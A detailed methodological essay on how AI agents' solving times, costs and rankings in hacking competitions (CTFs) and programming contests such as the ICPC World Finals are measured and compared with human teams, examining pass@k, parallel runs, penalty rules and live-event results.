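Teams in the 24-hour campus contest averaged about 2.2 people, so an average team had at most 53 person-hours. The real figure must be lower, since people slept, ate and went home. The sizes of the top teams are unknown, which matters because a team of four had up to 96 person-hours and a lone player had up to 24.

Tang and colleagues plot the agent's summed runtimes against the teams' elapsed time. This is fair if the operator has only one copy of the agent, but it compares one worker with about two. The table gives like-for-like comparisons, using the length of the whole event as the upper limit for the human team.

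| Measure | Leading agent | Average human team |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time, one copy | 14.7 hours | Up to 24 hours |
| Elapsed time, 17 copies | At least 84 minutes | Up to 24 hours |
| Total work | 14.7 agent-hours | Up to 53 person-hours |
| Cost | $95 in model fees | Up to about $3,200 in wages |

The wage figure uses the average salary for an American penetration tester cited by Lin and colleagues, which is $125,034 a year, or about $60 an hour. The comparison is rough at best, because the players were mostly students, nobody paid them by the hour, and the $95 leaves out the server and the developers' time. The average team also solved far fewer challenges than the agent did.

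Agent-hours and person-hours are not really the same unit. The campus agent cost about $6.50 an hour, while Lin and colleagues' agent cost $18.21 an hour in one configuration and $59 in another, which is nearly a tester's hourly salary.

### What repeated attempts hide

Evaluators often count a challenge as solved if the agent succeeds in at least one of k attempts, a measure called pass@k. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) uses three attempts, with limits of 245 minutes, 300 interactions per attempt and $40 per challenge. Its results don't distinguish challenges the agent solved on the first attempt from those it solved on the third.

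If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For example, an agent might solve a challenge in exactly 10 minutes in a quarter of its runs and fail after 60 minutes in the rest. Three attempts raise its success rate from 25% to 58%. The time recorded for those attempts depends on whether the operator runs them in parallel or one after another, and on which ones count.

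| Three attempts | Average minutes to the flag, when found | Average agent-minutes per challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Only the successful attempt counts | 10 | 6 |
| One after another, until one succeeds | 59 | 110 |
| All at once, stopping at the first flag | 10 | 93 |
| All at once, each running to its end | 10 | 143 |

Counting only the successful attempt's time gives the correct elapsed time when three copies of an agent run in parallel, but includes only a small fraction of the work they did. If the attempts ran one after another, it gives the wrong figure for both elapsed time and total work. An evaluator who reports a 58% success rate and a 10-minute solving time is therefore describing the performance of three copies running in parallel, even if they never ran that way.

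Running the attempts in parallel takes less total work than running them one after another, provided the operator stops them all at the first flag, because a success at minute 10 cuts short failures that would otherwise have lasted an hour. The saving would shrink or disappear if successes usually came near the end of the time limit.

Some evaluators count only the time of the fastest successful attempt. *Shell or Nothing* (2025) compares two penetration-testing agents, TermiAgent and VulnBot, and defines the time for each machine as the "shortest successful attempt duration". In its real-world scenario, TermiAgent took 18.67% of VulnBot's time to break into the same number of machines.

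Comparing agents by their shortest time favours an agent that succeeds more often, even if its typical success is no faster. Suppose successful runs are equally likely to take any time between 10 and 50 minutes. A single success takes 30 minutes on average, while the fastest of four takes 18. TermiAgent also broke into more machines overall, so this effect could explain part of its lead, though probably not all of it.

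In the campus contest, the leading agent spent $75 of its $95 total on second and third attempts, which earned no points. These were apparently all at the five challenges it failed, and cost $15 per challenge. With one attempt per challenge, it would have earned the same 4,900 points for about $20. If it spent money at the same rate in every failed attempt, and its successful attempts took four hours in total, one attempt per challenge would have cut its total runtime from 14.7 hours to 5.8.

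Nobody could have known this beforehand, and the same agent did find a flag on its third attempt with Opus 4.1. But a reader who knew only the 14.7 hours would badly misjudge how long this agent needs to find the flags it is able to find.

### Choosing the winner afterwards

Evaluators can also repeat a whole test and report the best result, and this can change which system wins. *1GC-7RC* (2026) gives agents seven research tasks and one graphics card. On a forecasting task, Claude Opus 4.7 had the best average over five runs, but Kimi K2.6 had the best single run.

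*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models eight attempts at each of 26 long engineering tasks. Counting only the best attempt at each task raised the scores of the seven strongest models by 14 to 18 points on a 100-point scale. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 by 44.2 to 41.6 on average, but Opus led by 0.1 points when only the best of the eight attempts counted.

That choice relies on a hidden grader that a user wouldn't have. On the tasks where Cole and colleagues could check, picking the attempt that did best on the cases visible to the agent recovered only about half the gain. CTFs are unusual because the platform confirms a correct flag at once. Anyone can run ten attempts and know which one worked, so pass@k describes something a competitor could do, as long as the time and money for all k attempts count.

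Choosing a prompt by its final score, as Tang and colleagues did for Claude Code, is harder to defend. If their six versions were equally good and the scores varied only by luck, with a standard deviation of 400 points, the best would on average score about 500 points above the typical one. That is more than the 300 points by which Claude Code trailed the leading agent.

The time and cost to count depend on whether the user knew which prompt to use at the start. If the user picks a prompt using old challenges and then runs it once on new ones, only that run should count, but if the user picks it by its score on the contest itself, every version should count. If the other five prompts used about as much time and money as the best one, all six cost around $340 and took 23 to 31 hours of runtime, compared with $57 and 4 to 5 hours for the reported version. However, a user who ran all six could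 also have submitted every flag that any version found, so those flags should count as well.

The same goes for picking the best agent and model. Based on Tang and colleagues' averages, running all 12 combinations cost roughly $1,700. Together they captured the same 12 flags as the leading agent did alone. A competitor who didn't know which combination to use could have run them all and scored 4,900 points, but at about 18 times the $95 cost of running only the best one.

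### One long attempt or several short ones?

A fixed amount of time can be used for one long attempt or several short ones. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, introduced this choice into comparisons with people in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks it released in November 2024. Eight hours, for instance, could be split into four two-hour attempts or 16 half-hour ones, with the best result counting. Cole and colleagues note that some agents did best with many 30-minute attempts and others with fewer two-hour ones.

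The human experts, by contrast, had a fixed eight hours, were told to get the best score they could, and were allowed to use AI tools, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Unlike a fresh copy of an agent, a person who starts over remembers what went wrong.

Newer models mostly do better with one long run. Cole and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on five tasks, either once with the full time limit or twice with half the limit each, keeping the half-length result that did better on the visible cases. The full-length run scored 5.7 points higher. It would still have scored 3.4 points higher if they had used the hidden scores to choose between the two short runs.

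In *Infrathon*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that whether several short runs can match one long run depends on the task. They gave GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 six jobs speeding up the software that trains and runs AI models. The best of four quarter-length runs reached 102.6% of the performance of one full-length run on single computations, 96.9% on components, and 77.3% on complete systems. The four short runs used the same number of GPU-hours as the long one, but they were independent, so they could have been run at the same time and finished in a quarter of the time. For a complete system, that means six hours instead of 24, with about 23% lower performance.

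*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that write programs to control robots. On the hardest simulated tasks, it compared one two-hour session with the best of three 40-minute attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash typically had their first success after 21 and 36 minutes, respectively, and did slightly better with three attempts. The other three models typically needed about an hour or more to succeed for the first time, and did 5 to 24 points worse with three attempts. Kimi K3, one of these three, submitted a program in 68% of its long sessions but only 10% of its short ones.

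Short attempts work well if the agent usually succeeds before they end. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) filled six hours with as many machine-learning runs as would fit. Single runs kept improving with longer limits, but the best result of the six hours stopped improving once each run had about three hours. For a CTF agent, an evaluator can check whether successes tend to come early in the time budget. The leading campus agent's did, at about 20 minutes each if they took four hours in total. This suggests that short attempts suited the challenges it could solve, but it doesn't show whether one long, uninterrupted run would have solved any of the other five.

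Evaluators can't learn how an agent would score with half the time by cutting off the record of a longer run at the halfway point. In tests by Cole and colleagues, Opus 5.5 paced itself by the limit it was given. It scored 14.3 points higher on an aircraft-design task when told it had eight hours instead of four, even though 38 of its 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours.

### Buying time with money

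There is a good case for letting parallel copies count in an agent's favour. Someone whose systems are under attack cares how soon the attacker gets in, not how many copies took part. Copies don't have to be recruited, and on self-contained CTF challenges they barely need to coordinate. Adding up the copies' runtimes hides this advantage. The advantage would be smaller on a long attack where each step depends on the one before.

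But elapsed time then depends heavily on how much the operator spends. Suppose a slow agent takes an hour on each of 20 challenges and a fast one takes ten minutes. Twenty copies of the slow agent running in parallel finish in an hour, while one copy of the fast agent needs 3 hours 20 minutes. At the same hourly rate per copy, the slow agent costs six times as much. A chart of score against elapsed time would show the slow agent well ahead, and readers would need a second chart, of score against cost, to see why.

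Human teams can also gain working time by adding players. If an agent is allowed any number of copies and attempts, the fair comparison is arguably with all the human competitors combined. Together, the 43 campus teams solved 14 of the 17 challenges, two more than all 12 agent combinations together, though the teams had up to 2,280 person-hours.

Published results show that the winner can change depending on whether systems are compared by time, tokens, cost or number of executions. In Cole and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest at the full time limit, but GPT-6 Astra scored highest at every token count its runs reached. GPT-6.1 Sol was the best choice for most budgets up to about $50 per attempt. At full length, it scored only three points less than Astra and cost less than a quarter as much. *AIM* (2026), a method for automating research, reached its best scores in less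 clock time than its rivals but tended to need more executions.

Comparing cost instead of time can also reverse the result between agents and people. On cryptography challenges, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' agent took more than twice as long as the human solvers (2 hours 39 minutes against 1 hour 15 minutes) but cost $2 against an estimated $60. The human estimate depends on first-blood times, which are a flawed measure, but with a thirtyfold gap it could be far too high and the agent would still be cheaper.

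Another approach is to limit both quantities from the start. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts at planning experiments, allows each AI run 40 GPU-hours and 120 hours of clock time. A CTF could similarly give each agent the 24 hours of the event and, say, $100 for all its copies and attempts. The operator would then have to decide, as human teams do, which challenges deserve more effort and when to give up on one.

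## How do programming contests charge for time and failure?

For decades, programming contests have ranked competitors by the problems they solve and the time they take. In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three university students write programs to solve a set of algorithmic problems. Judges test each submitted program and accept or reject it. The season ends with the five-hour World Finals.

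According to the World Finals rules published by ICPC, the team that solves the most problems wins. Teams with equally many are ranked by total time, lowest first:

total time = sum, over the problems solved, of (minute of acceptance + 20 × earlier rejected submissions)

The minutes run from the start of the contest, not from when the team opened the problem. Programs that fail to compile add no penalty. A problem the team never solves adds nothing to the total, no matter how long the team worked on it or how many wrong programs it submitted.

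The 20-minute penalty for each rejected submission is a convention. A forum answer on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, describes a variant that adds 10 minutes instead. The choice rarely matters much, because it only affects the order of teams that solved the same number of problems. At the 2025 World Finals, a 10-minute penalty would have swapped the teams in ninth and tenth place, and both would still have won silver medals.

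### Scoring the same results twice

Suppose three teams enter a five-hour contest with four problems. The last column shows the ICPC total plus 300 minutes, the full length of the contest, for each unsolved problem.

| Team | Solved at minute | Rejected submissions on those problems | ICPC total | Total with full-budget charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40, 150, 290 | 1 | 500 | 800 |
| Y | 50, 70 | 0 | 120 | 720 |
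| Z | 30, 60 | 2 | 130 | 730 |

Under the ICPC rule, X wins because it solved three problems, and Y beats Z on time. Ranking by the lowest total with the full-budget charge instead puts Y first and X last.

The same thing happens with real results. The final ICPC (2025) scoreboard covers 139 teams and 12 problems. The table shows what would happen to five of those teams if each unsolved problem added 300 minutes and the lowest total won.

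| Team | Solved | ICPC total | Official rank | Total with full-budget charge | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Petersburg State University | 11 | 1,478 | 1 | 1,778 | 3 |
| University of Tokyo | 10 | 1,116 | 2 | 1,716 | 1 |
| Beijing Jiaotong University | 10 | 1,425 | 3 | 2,025 | 12 |
| Tsinghua University | 9 | 865 | 4 | 1,765 | 2 |
| HSE University | 8 | 653 | 18 | 1,853 | 5 |

Under the full-budget charge, which adds 300 minutes for each unsolved problem, St. Petersburg would have lost the title because of its slow solutions and ten rejected submissions. It solved problem G at minute 298 after two rejections, which added 338 minutes to its total. Leaving G unsolved would have added only 300, so the team would have scored better by not solving it. Without the 20-minute penalties for rejected submissions, St. Petersburg would have stayed first under either rule.

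### How the clock charges for failure

The ICPC rule seems lenient towards failure, but a live contest already makes teams pay for it. Suppose a team works on one problem at a time and spends an hour on a dead end. Every problem it solves afterwards comes an hour later. If there are four of those, the dead end adds 240 minutes to its total. In general, the contest clock charges a failure:

length of the failure × number of problems solved after it

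A dead end in the last hour adds no penalty time if it delays no later solution. But any lost hour can keep a team from solving another problem, which affects its rank more than any number of penalty minutes. St. Petersburg solved problem G with two minutes to spare. Without that solution, it would have had ten problems and 1,140 minutes, and Tokyo would have won by 24 minutes.

A team's total time is lower when its members divide the work. Each team has three people and one computer, so one member can think about a hard problem while another types the solution to an easier one. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign submitted 16 programs for problem G and never solved it. Those submissions added nothing to its total time, though team members must have spent time on them.

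An ICPC total also doesn't measure how long a team worked. St. Petersburg's total was 1,478 minutes, or almost 25 hours, in a five-hour contest, because the time for each solution is counted from the start of the contest and the times overlap. That total is not comparable to an agent's cumulative runtime.

### Why this fails for separate runs

The ICPC formula leaves out time spent on unsolved problems. This is reasonable in a contest, where all problems share one clock and time spent on a failure delays later solutions. When an evaluator runs an agent separately on each problem, every run has its own clock, so a failure on one problem cannot delay the others. Applying the formula to those runtimes adds up the time spent on solved problems and any penalties for rejected submissions, but the time spent on failures no longer affects the total.

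Suppose an agent solves one problem in 20 minutes, fails another after 100 and solves a third in 30. If each problem has its own clock, the solve times total 50 minutes. If a single copy of the agent had tried the problems in that order on one contest clock, it would have solved two at minutes 20 and 150, for a total of 170. If it had tried the failed problem first and kept the other two in order, it would have solved them at minutes 120 and 150, for a total of 270.

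Giving each problem its own clock lowers an agent's total time even if the agent never fails. Suppose an agent needs 20 minutes for each of ten problems. If ten copies start together, each solves its problem at minute 20, and the total is 200 minutes. If one copy takes the problems in turn, its solutions arrive at minutes 20, 40, 60 and so on, and the total is 1,100. Tokyo's total for ten problems was 1,116, so the same agent would look either more than five times as fast as Tokyo or about equal to it.

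To get an accurate ICPC total for one copy of an agent, an evaluator therefore has to run one clock for the whole problem set, or place the separate runs end to end in an order fixed beforehand.

### The 2025 World Finals

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both ran AI systems on the 2025 World Finals problems. The problems were new and the systems had the same five hours as the students, so their results are much easier to compare with the students' results than those of an agent tested later.

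Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, report that a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 of the 12 problems in a total of 677 minutes. They say this would have ranked second among the university teams. The system competed in a remote online environment under ICPC rules and started ten minutes after the students. It solved eight problems within 45 minutes and two more within three hours. The ten included problem C, which no university team solved.

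Gemini's second place does not depend on which start time is used. If its 677 minutes run from its own start, counting from the students' start adds ten minutes to each of its ten solutions and brings the total to 777, still far below Tokyo's 1,116. Even the slowest possible ten solutions would have placed it fourth, ahead of every team that solved nine. Under the full-budget charge, Gemini would have placed first, with 1,277 minutes to Tokyo's 1,716.

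The 677 minutes are weaker evidence about speed. Lin and Cheng explain that several Gemini agents proposed solutions to a problem, ran and tested them, then improved them using all the attempts. Lin and Cheng don't report how many agents ran, or whether the system worked on all the problems at the same time. ICPC confirmed that the submitted solutions were complete and accepted, but didn't review the system that produced them.

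Lin and Cheng also publish a chart comparing Gemini's time on each problem with the fastest university team's. These fastest times, known as first bloods, came from at least ten different teams. For the 11 problems that people solved, they add up to 744 minutes, about half the champion's total, so no team came close to that speed across the whole set.

OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying that the system solved 11 on the first submission and the hardest on the ninth. Under the ICPC rule, those eight rejections added 160 penalty minutes. The penalty could not have affected the system's place, because no university team solved more than 11 problems and the ICPC ranks by problems solved before it considers time.

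Rohaninejad describes a group of general-purpose models in which GPT-5 and an experimental model wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. The models could run code but had no internet access. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025), OpenAI says its system received the same PDF as the students and sent its solutions to an official judge.

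It is less certain that the conditions were the same. Commenters on a Codeforces post by jonathanirvings quote a statement that OpenAI's team "was not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment", but they don't give its source. One of them suspects that OpenAI ran a copy of the system on every problem at once, because the submissions came so close together. A team sharing one computer could not do this. Another commenter asks how many solutions the systems generated before choosing one. ICPC counts only programs submitted to the judges, so a system can write and discard thousands of candidates without penalty.

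### Contests in 2026

ICPC has scheduled the 2026 World Finals for 15–20 November in Dubai. Two other contests this year already have AI results, and in both the AI system scored more points than any human.

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a system built on a Nemotron language model and run during the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. It scored 535.4 points out of 600, while the best contestant scored 498.27 and a gold medal required 361.12. The system had the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants.

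Those limits don't cover the work a system does between submissions, so it can make more attempts than it submits. The paper's method, GenCorrect, repeatedly generates, evaluates and refines solutions. On the 2025 olympiad's problems, it raised a smaller model's score from 291 points, well short of gold, to 468, enough for a gold medal.

The other contest was the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that an OpenAI system solved all five problems in the algorithm division and scored 8,300 points, compared with 4,300 for the best human. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) adds that the contest lasted seven hours and that two of the problems were solved by none of the 12 human finalists.

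The live clock in this contest captured time spent on failed attempts, which a list of solve times leaves out. The system solved three of the problems quickly. After two hours, it had made several attempts at the other two without solving either. It solved one after about three hours and the other later still. In tests on earlier contests, it had typically solved every problem in under an hour.

OpenAI also won the contest's other division, in which competitors look for the best solution they can find to an open-ended problem. Przemysław Dębiak, who had won that division the year before, told Understanding AI that people would probably need at least a few more days to match the system's score, but he stressed that this was hard to predict.

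### Ratings for contests a model never entered

Researchers more often run a model on problems from a past contest and estimate where it would have finished. In the best-known early case, DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022) had an estimated average rank in the top 54.3% of entrants in simulated Codeforces contests.

To make such an estimate, researchers find out which problems the model solves and assign each solution a submission time and a number of earlier rejections. They then insert the result into the final standings and calculate the rating of a contestant who would be expected to finish in that place. The choice of submission times is the doubtful step. Researchers could use the model's actual running time, which depends on how many machines they have, or a typical human solving time. A cautious researcher could assume that every solution was submitted in the last minute of the contest.

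At the 2025 World Finals, 22 teams solved eight problems, so a model that also solved eight could finish anywhere from 18th to 40th, depending only on its assigned time. Forty teams solved five problems, so a model that solved five could finish anywhere from 89th to 129th.

These differences carry over to ratings. In the Elo system, which Codeforces ratings resemble, a competitor who beats a share p of equally rated opponents has a rating that differs from theirs by:

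400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

If all 139 teams had the same rating, the model with five solved problems would rate 95 points below them with the fastest times and 426 points below with the slowest, a difference of about 330 points for the same five programs. With eight solved problems, the difference would be about 180 points. The exact figures would change with real teams, whose ratings differ, but a simulated rating reported without its timing assumption could easily be off by a few hundred points. Timing would not affect the rating of a system that solved more problems than every team.

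The number of submissions allowed can matter even more. *ARIADNE* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a code-writing agent on complete past contests, including an ICPC regional contest in Shenyang with 13 problems. The agent solved 3 of the 13 with one attempt per problem, 6 with up to three attempts and 7 with up to five.

If those attempts had been successive submissions, the agent would have had between 6 and 10 rejections on the problems it solved, adding 120 to 200 penalty minutes. At the World Finals, the University of British Columbia came 44th with seven problems and 774 minutes. Adding 120 minutes to its time would have moved it down to 52nd, and adding 200 would have moved it down to 58th. A researcher who ignores the rejected attempts would therefore rank the agent several places too high. But the agent solves four more problems with five attempts than with one, and under the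 ICPC rule no saving in time could make up for losing them.

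## What happened when agents entered live hacking competitions?

When an agent competes during the event, the organisers time its flags on the same clock as everyone else's and rank it under their own rules. As in a live programming contest, the recorded time already includes any delay that failed attempts cause, so nobody has to decide how much time to add for them.

Hugglestone, Chacko and colleagues (2026), in *STRIATUM-CTF*, tested one agent both in the lab and in a live contest. In the lab, the agent received one of four amounts of written guidance and had 60 minutes per run. When each failure was counted as 60 minutes, it averaged 17.1 minutes with the most guidance and 20.1 with the least. On successful runs alone, it was slower with the most guidance, averaging 10.5 minutes compared with 8.7 with the least. The researchers then entered the agent in a four-hour CTF at their own university,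 Florida State. Its result there didn't depend on how failures were counted, and it finished first with 215 points to the runner-up's 205.

Developers who enter a live event still decide when the agent starts and stops, how many copies run and how much people help. They also choose which point in the event to report results from. Most published accounts come from the agents' developers or the events' hosts, both of whom benefit from a striking result.

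### One flag short

Palisade Research, where Petrov and Volkov work, ran the 48-hour AI vs. Humans contest with Hack The Box in March 2025 and entered two of the seven agents. Four agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges. Of the 403 registered teams, 158 solved at least one challenge. The best agent, CAI from Alias Robotics, came 20th. Its developers had claimed it was 11 times faster than people.

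Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) reports that 19 human teams solved all 20 challenges, so a team with 19 flags could finish no higher than 20th. The agent in 34th place had 18 flags, so places 20 to 33 went to 14 teams with 19 flags each. CAI was the fastest of those 14, so solving the same challenges faster would not have raised its rank, but one more flag would have.

Petrov and Volkov were surprised that the top human teams could keep up with the agents, so they asked the players how they did it. The players credited long experience with the standard techniques for such challenges. Many of the top teams had five members, according to Hack The Box, but a team of two came second.

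The organisers had chosen challenges that suited the agents. All the challenges involved cryptography or reverse engineering, and competitors could solve them without interacting with another machine. The organisers expected agents to solve about half of the challenges. The agents did much better, so only time separated many of them.

The same agents did far worse a week later at Cyber Apocalypse, a five-day Hack The Box contest with 62 challenges and 8,129 registered teams. CAI solved 20 challenges and came 859th. Palisade's agent based on Claude Code, which had finished 21st at AI vs. Humans, solved five and came 2,496th. About two-thirds of the challenges required agents to interact with external machines, and Palisade had not designed its agents for that.

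### A late start

Anthropic, which develops Claude, also entered AI vs. Humans. Its researcher started Claude 32 minutes late. Claude solved 19 challenges and came 30th of 161 teams. When Anthropic replotted the results as if Claude had started on time, Claude came 22nd.

The 32-minute delay was about 1% of the contest, but it lowered the ranking by eight places because so many teams had the same number of flags. With fewer ties, it might have made no difference.

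Anthropic also writes that with an earlier start, Claude would have been first among the eight AI teams instead of fourth. This is hard to reconcile with Petrov and Volkov's table, which has other agents in 20th and 21st place, ahead of the 22nd place Claude would have taken. They list seven agents, four with 19 flags, while Hack The Box counts eight AI teams, five with 19 flags. These sources may have used different versions of the scoreboard. An earlier start would clearly have helped Claude, but it is less certain that Claude would have been the first AI team.

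Anthropic also corrected only Claude's time for a late start, although human teams start late too. A fair comparison would adjust for every team's delay or for none.

Part of Claude's speed came from running several copies on different challenges at once, but it kept pace with the fastest human team for only about the first 17 minutes. Anthropic suggests that running a separate copy on each of the 20 challenges might have been faster.

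### Early places and final places

An agent's rank can also change greatly after its early solves. The table shows five events for which the developers report an early or peak place. All the early places come from Anthropic or from Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who develop CAI.

| Event | Agent | Early or peak place | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | CAI | 6th after 3 hours | 20th |
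| Cyber Apocalypse | CAI | 22nd after 3 hours | 859th |
| Airbnb | Claude | 4th after 1 hour | 39th |
| Dragos | CAI | 1st at hours 7 to 8 | 6th |
| Pointer Overflow | CAI | 14th at its peak | 21st |

Airbnb's invitation-only contest in June 2025 had about 180 teams from technology companies, with up to five people each. Claude solved 13 of the 30 challenges in the first hour. It solved only two more over the next two days, and 35 teams overtook it.

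At AI vs. Humans, CAI's developers paused it after three hours, when it had 19 flags. Fourteen more teams then passed it by completing all 20 challenges. Running it longer might not have prevented this, because no AI team solved the remaining challenge. At Cyber Apocalypse, the developers also stopped CAI after three hours, but it had solved only 20 of 62 challenges, so more time could have made a much larger difference.

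Why do agents lead early and then fall back? Suppose an agent runs a copy on each of 30 challenges, solves 15 in the first hour and never solves another. A human team solves one challenge every two hours. The team draws level with the agent at hour 30, so the agent wins a 24-hour contest by 15 flags to 12 but loses a 48-hour contest by 24 to 15. In general, if the agent gets its flags quickly:

catch-up time = number of challenges the agent can solve / number the team solves per hour

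Doubling the agent's speed in the first hour would not change when the team catches up. An early ranking mostly shows how quickly the agent solves the challenges it can handle, but by the end of a long event, how many it can handle matters more.

Human teams slow down too, because they tend to solve the easier challenges first. At the Dragos contest, the top five teams averaged about nine solves in the first hour and 11 in the next six hours, but only about five on the second day. Those late solves changed the ranking because the agent made none that day.

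Early rankings also include human teams that have barely started. The team that finished ninth in the Dragos competition had no points for the first three hours, so an agent ahead of it at hour two was not necessarily faster at solving challenges.

### Peaks and percentages

A competitor's peak rank is the best place it held at any point during the competition. It is always at least as good as the final place, so comparing one competitor's peak with other teams' final results is unfair. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that CAI's peak places at five events beat 99% of teams on average. The same calculation using its final places gives about 96%.

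Those percentages understate the change because they include every registered team. At Cyber Apocalypse, CAI fell from 22nd to 859th, but its figure fell only from 99.7% to 89%. More than half of the registered teams never solved a challenge. One of Palisade's agents solved two of the 62 challenges and finished ahead of 60% of the registered teams, but it was in the bottom fifth of teams that solved at least one.

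The same issue affects AI vs. Humans, where 20th place was in the top 5% of registered teams but only the top 13% of those that captured at least one flag. Counting registered teams that never played improves the percentile rank of every active competitor, including the agents.

### What the pause cost at Dragos

*Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the October 2025 Dragos contest, which had 34 challenges and more than 1,000 teams. CAI solved its last challenge at 20.3 hours, and its developers paused it at hour 24.

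CAI's pause explains less of its sixth-place finish than it seems to. Before deductions for hints, CAI had 18,900 points at hour 24, level with the eventual winner, and had solved all but two challenges. No team solved one of these, and only the top three solved the other, a 1,000-point program called "Moot Force" that CAI had already tried and failed to solve with human help. A second day of running could therefore have improved its score only if it had solved "Moot Force".

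The teams in fourth and fifth place also finished with 18,900 points before deductions, and both reached that score after CAI did. If the organisers had ranked these three teams by who reached that score first, CAI would have been fourth. It probably came sixth because it lost points for opening every available hint. Its developers had it do this to test how the agent worked with plenty of information.

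In the same contest, claims about speed depend on the score chosen for the comparison. The table gives times in hours and minutes, again before hint deductions, and CAI's rank by time among the final top ten teams.

| Score reached | CAI | Fastest human team of the ten | CAI's order of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0:14 | 0:11 | 5th |
| 5,000 | 3:27 | 1:39 | 7th |
| 10,000 | 5:25 | 5:35 | 1st |
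| 15,000 | 8:34 | 9:17 | 1st |

CAI took more than twice as long as the fastest human team to reach 5,000 points, but it led at 10,000. Its developers emphasise the 10,000-point mark, where CAI had earned points 37% faster than the average of the five highest-placed teams. That average includes a team that took more than 20 hours to get there. CAI's rate was only 3% higher than that of the fastest human team.

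### The people behind the agent

CAI started slowly at Dragos partly because its operators had to retrieve the challenges, submit the flags and give occasional hints, and the first hour included many short challenges that needed this help. On one 400-point challenge, CAI worked for 4 minutes 42 seconds, but the scoreboard recorded 6 minutes 38 seconds. The developers attribute the difference to the delay in submitting the flag.

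Anthropic saw a similar effect at picoCTF in 2025, where Claude solved 32 of 41 challenges and came 297th of 10,460 teams. Its score rose most slowly while a researcher copied information into a chat window by hand, and much faster when Claude could use security tools directly.

An event clock should include these delays if it is used to measure how the agent and its operators performed together, but the resulting time does not show how fast the agent would be without the delays. Operators can also make an agent faster, since a well-timed hint may save hours of failed attempts. A report of a live result therefore needs to include what the operators did as well as the agent's rank.

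### Curves that kept rising

The Florida State agent made its last solve at minute 233 of 240 and finished with 26 solves, two more than any other team. Its ten-point lead was worth little more than an average solve, so ending the event earlier might have changed the winner. Hugglestone and colleagues stress that this was one event, and that repeated lab runs of their agent sometimes gave different results. Most of the human competitors were students who had taken the university's offensive security course.

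CAI also kept scoring at NeuroGrid, a 72-hour Hack The Box contest in November 2025, but its scoring rate fell tenfold after the first six hours. It earned 20,842 points in those six hours, about 3,470 an hour, and then about 350 an hour until it finished with 33,917 after 43 hours. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that it avoided the slowdown that affected its rivals, and cite its average of 787 points an hour, which includes the very fast start. The scoring rates of two rivals they criticise for slowing down fell only about fivefold between their first 12 hours and their last 24.

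CAI won NeuroGrid's ranking of 155 teams, all of them AI. Human teams attempted the same challenges in a separate ranking, and one of them solved all 36, while the best AI team solved 32. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues nevertheless count NeuroGrid among the results showing that Jeopardy CTFs are a "solved game" for good agents.

Newer systems may be better at making progress after getting stuck. The Decoder reports that an OpenAI system lost an early lead at a ten-hour AtCoder programming final in 2025 and came second. At the 2026 algorithm final, OpenAI's system was stuck on two problems for hours before solving both. The contests were different, so the results don't directly measure improvement, but they are a reason not to assume that current hacking agents will stop scoring as early as those of 2025 did.

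### Events with few solves

Accounts of successful entries can give a misleading picture of how agents do in general, but Anthropic's account also includes failures. Claude solved nothing at PlaidCTF or in the DEF CON qualifier, both held in April 2025 and much harder than most CTFs. About 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved nothing. A ranking from such a contest shows almost nothing about speed, because most entrants have no solve times to compare.

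In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) tested two agents built by other people, using three models, in five live CTFs in 2025. The agents' average success rate was 6.3%, compared with 14.4% on an older set of published challenges. The researchers think the higher rate may partly reflect solutions in the models' training data. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all now outdated, so the low rate in live CTFs is weak evidence of what current agents could do.

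Their method also makes it hard to judge an agent's speed from the public scoreboard. Lee and colleagues used one account for all the agents to avoid filling the contest with extra teams, and their software passed on only the first correct flag for each challenge. The scoreboard therefore showed the earliest solution from any of six combinations of agent and model. They also kept separate records for each agent, which are the ones to use for a comparison.

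### Faster and slower at the same event

Hack The Box used the NeuroGrid competition to compare AI teams with human-only teams on the same 36 challenges. People supervised the AI teams, so the competition did not test agents working alone. A total of 120 AI teams and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one challenge.

Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* reports that AI teams were 43% faster than human teams among all teams that solved at least one challenge, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports that they were "marginally slower on average". Hack The Box compared median solve times for each challenge, while the figure in Help Net Security's article appears to use a different average.

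A small example shows how both claims could be true. Suppose two human teams solve a challenge, at hours 5 and 10, and five AI teams solve it, at hours 3, 4, 5, 30 and 40. The AI teams look faster by the median (5 hours versus 7.5) but slower by the mean (16.4 hours versus 7.5). The late solves raise the AI mean even though they are successes that a weaker group of teams might never have achieved.

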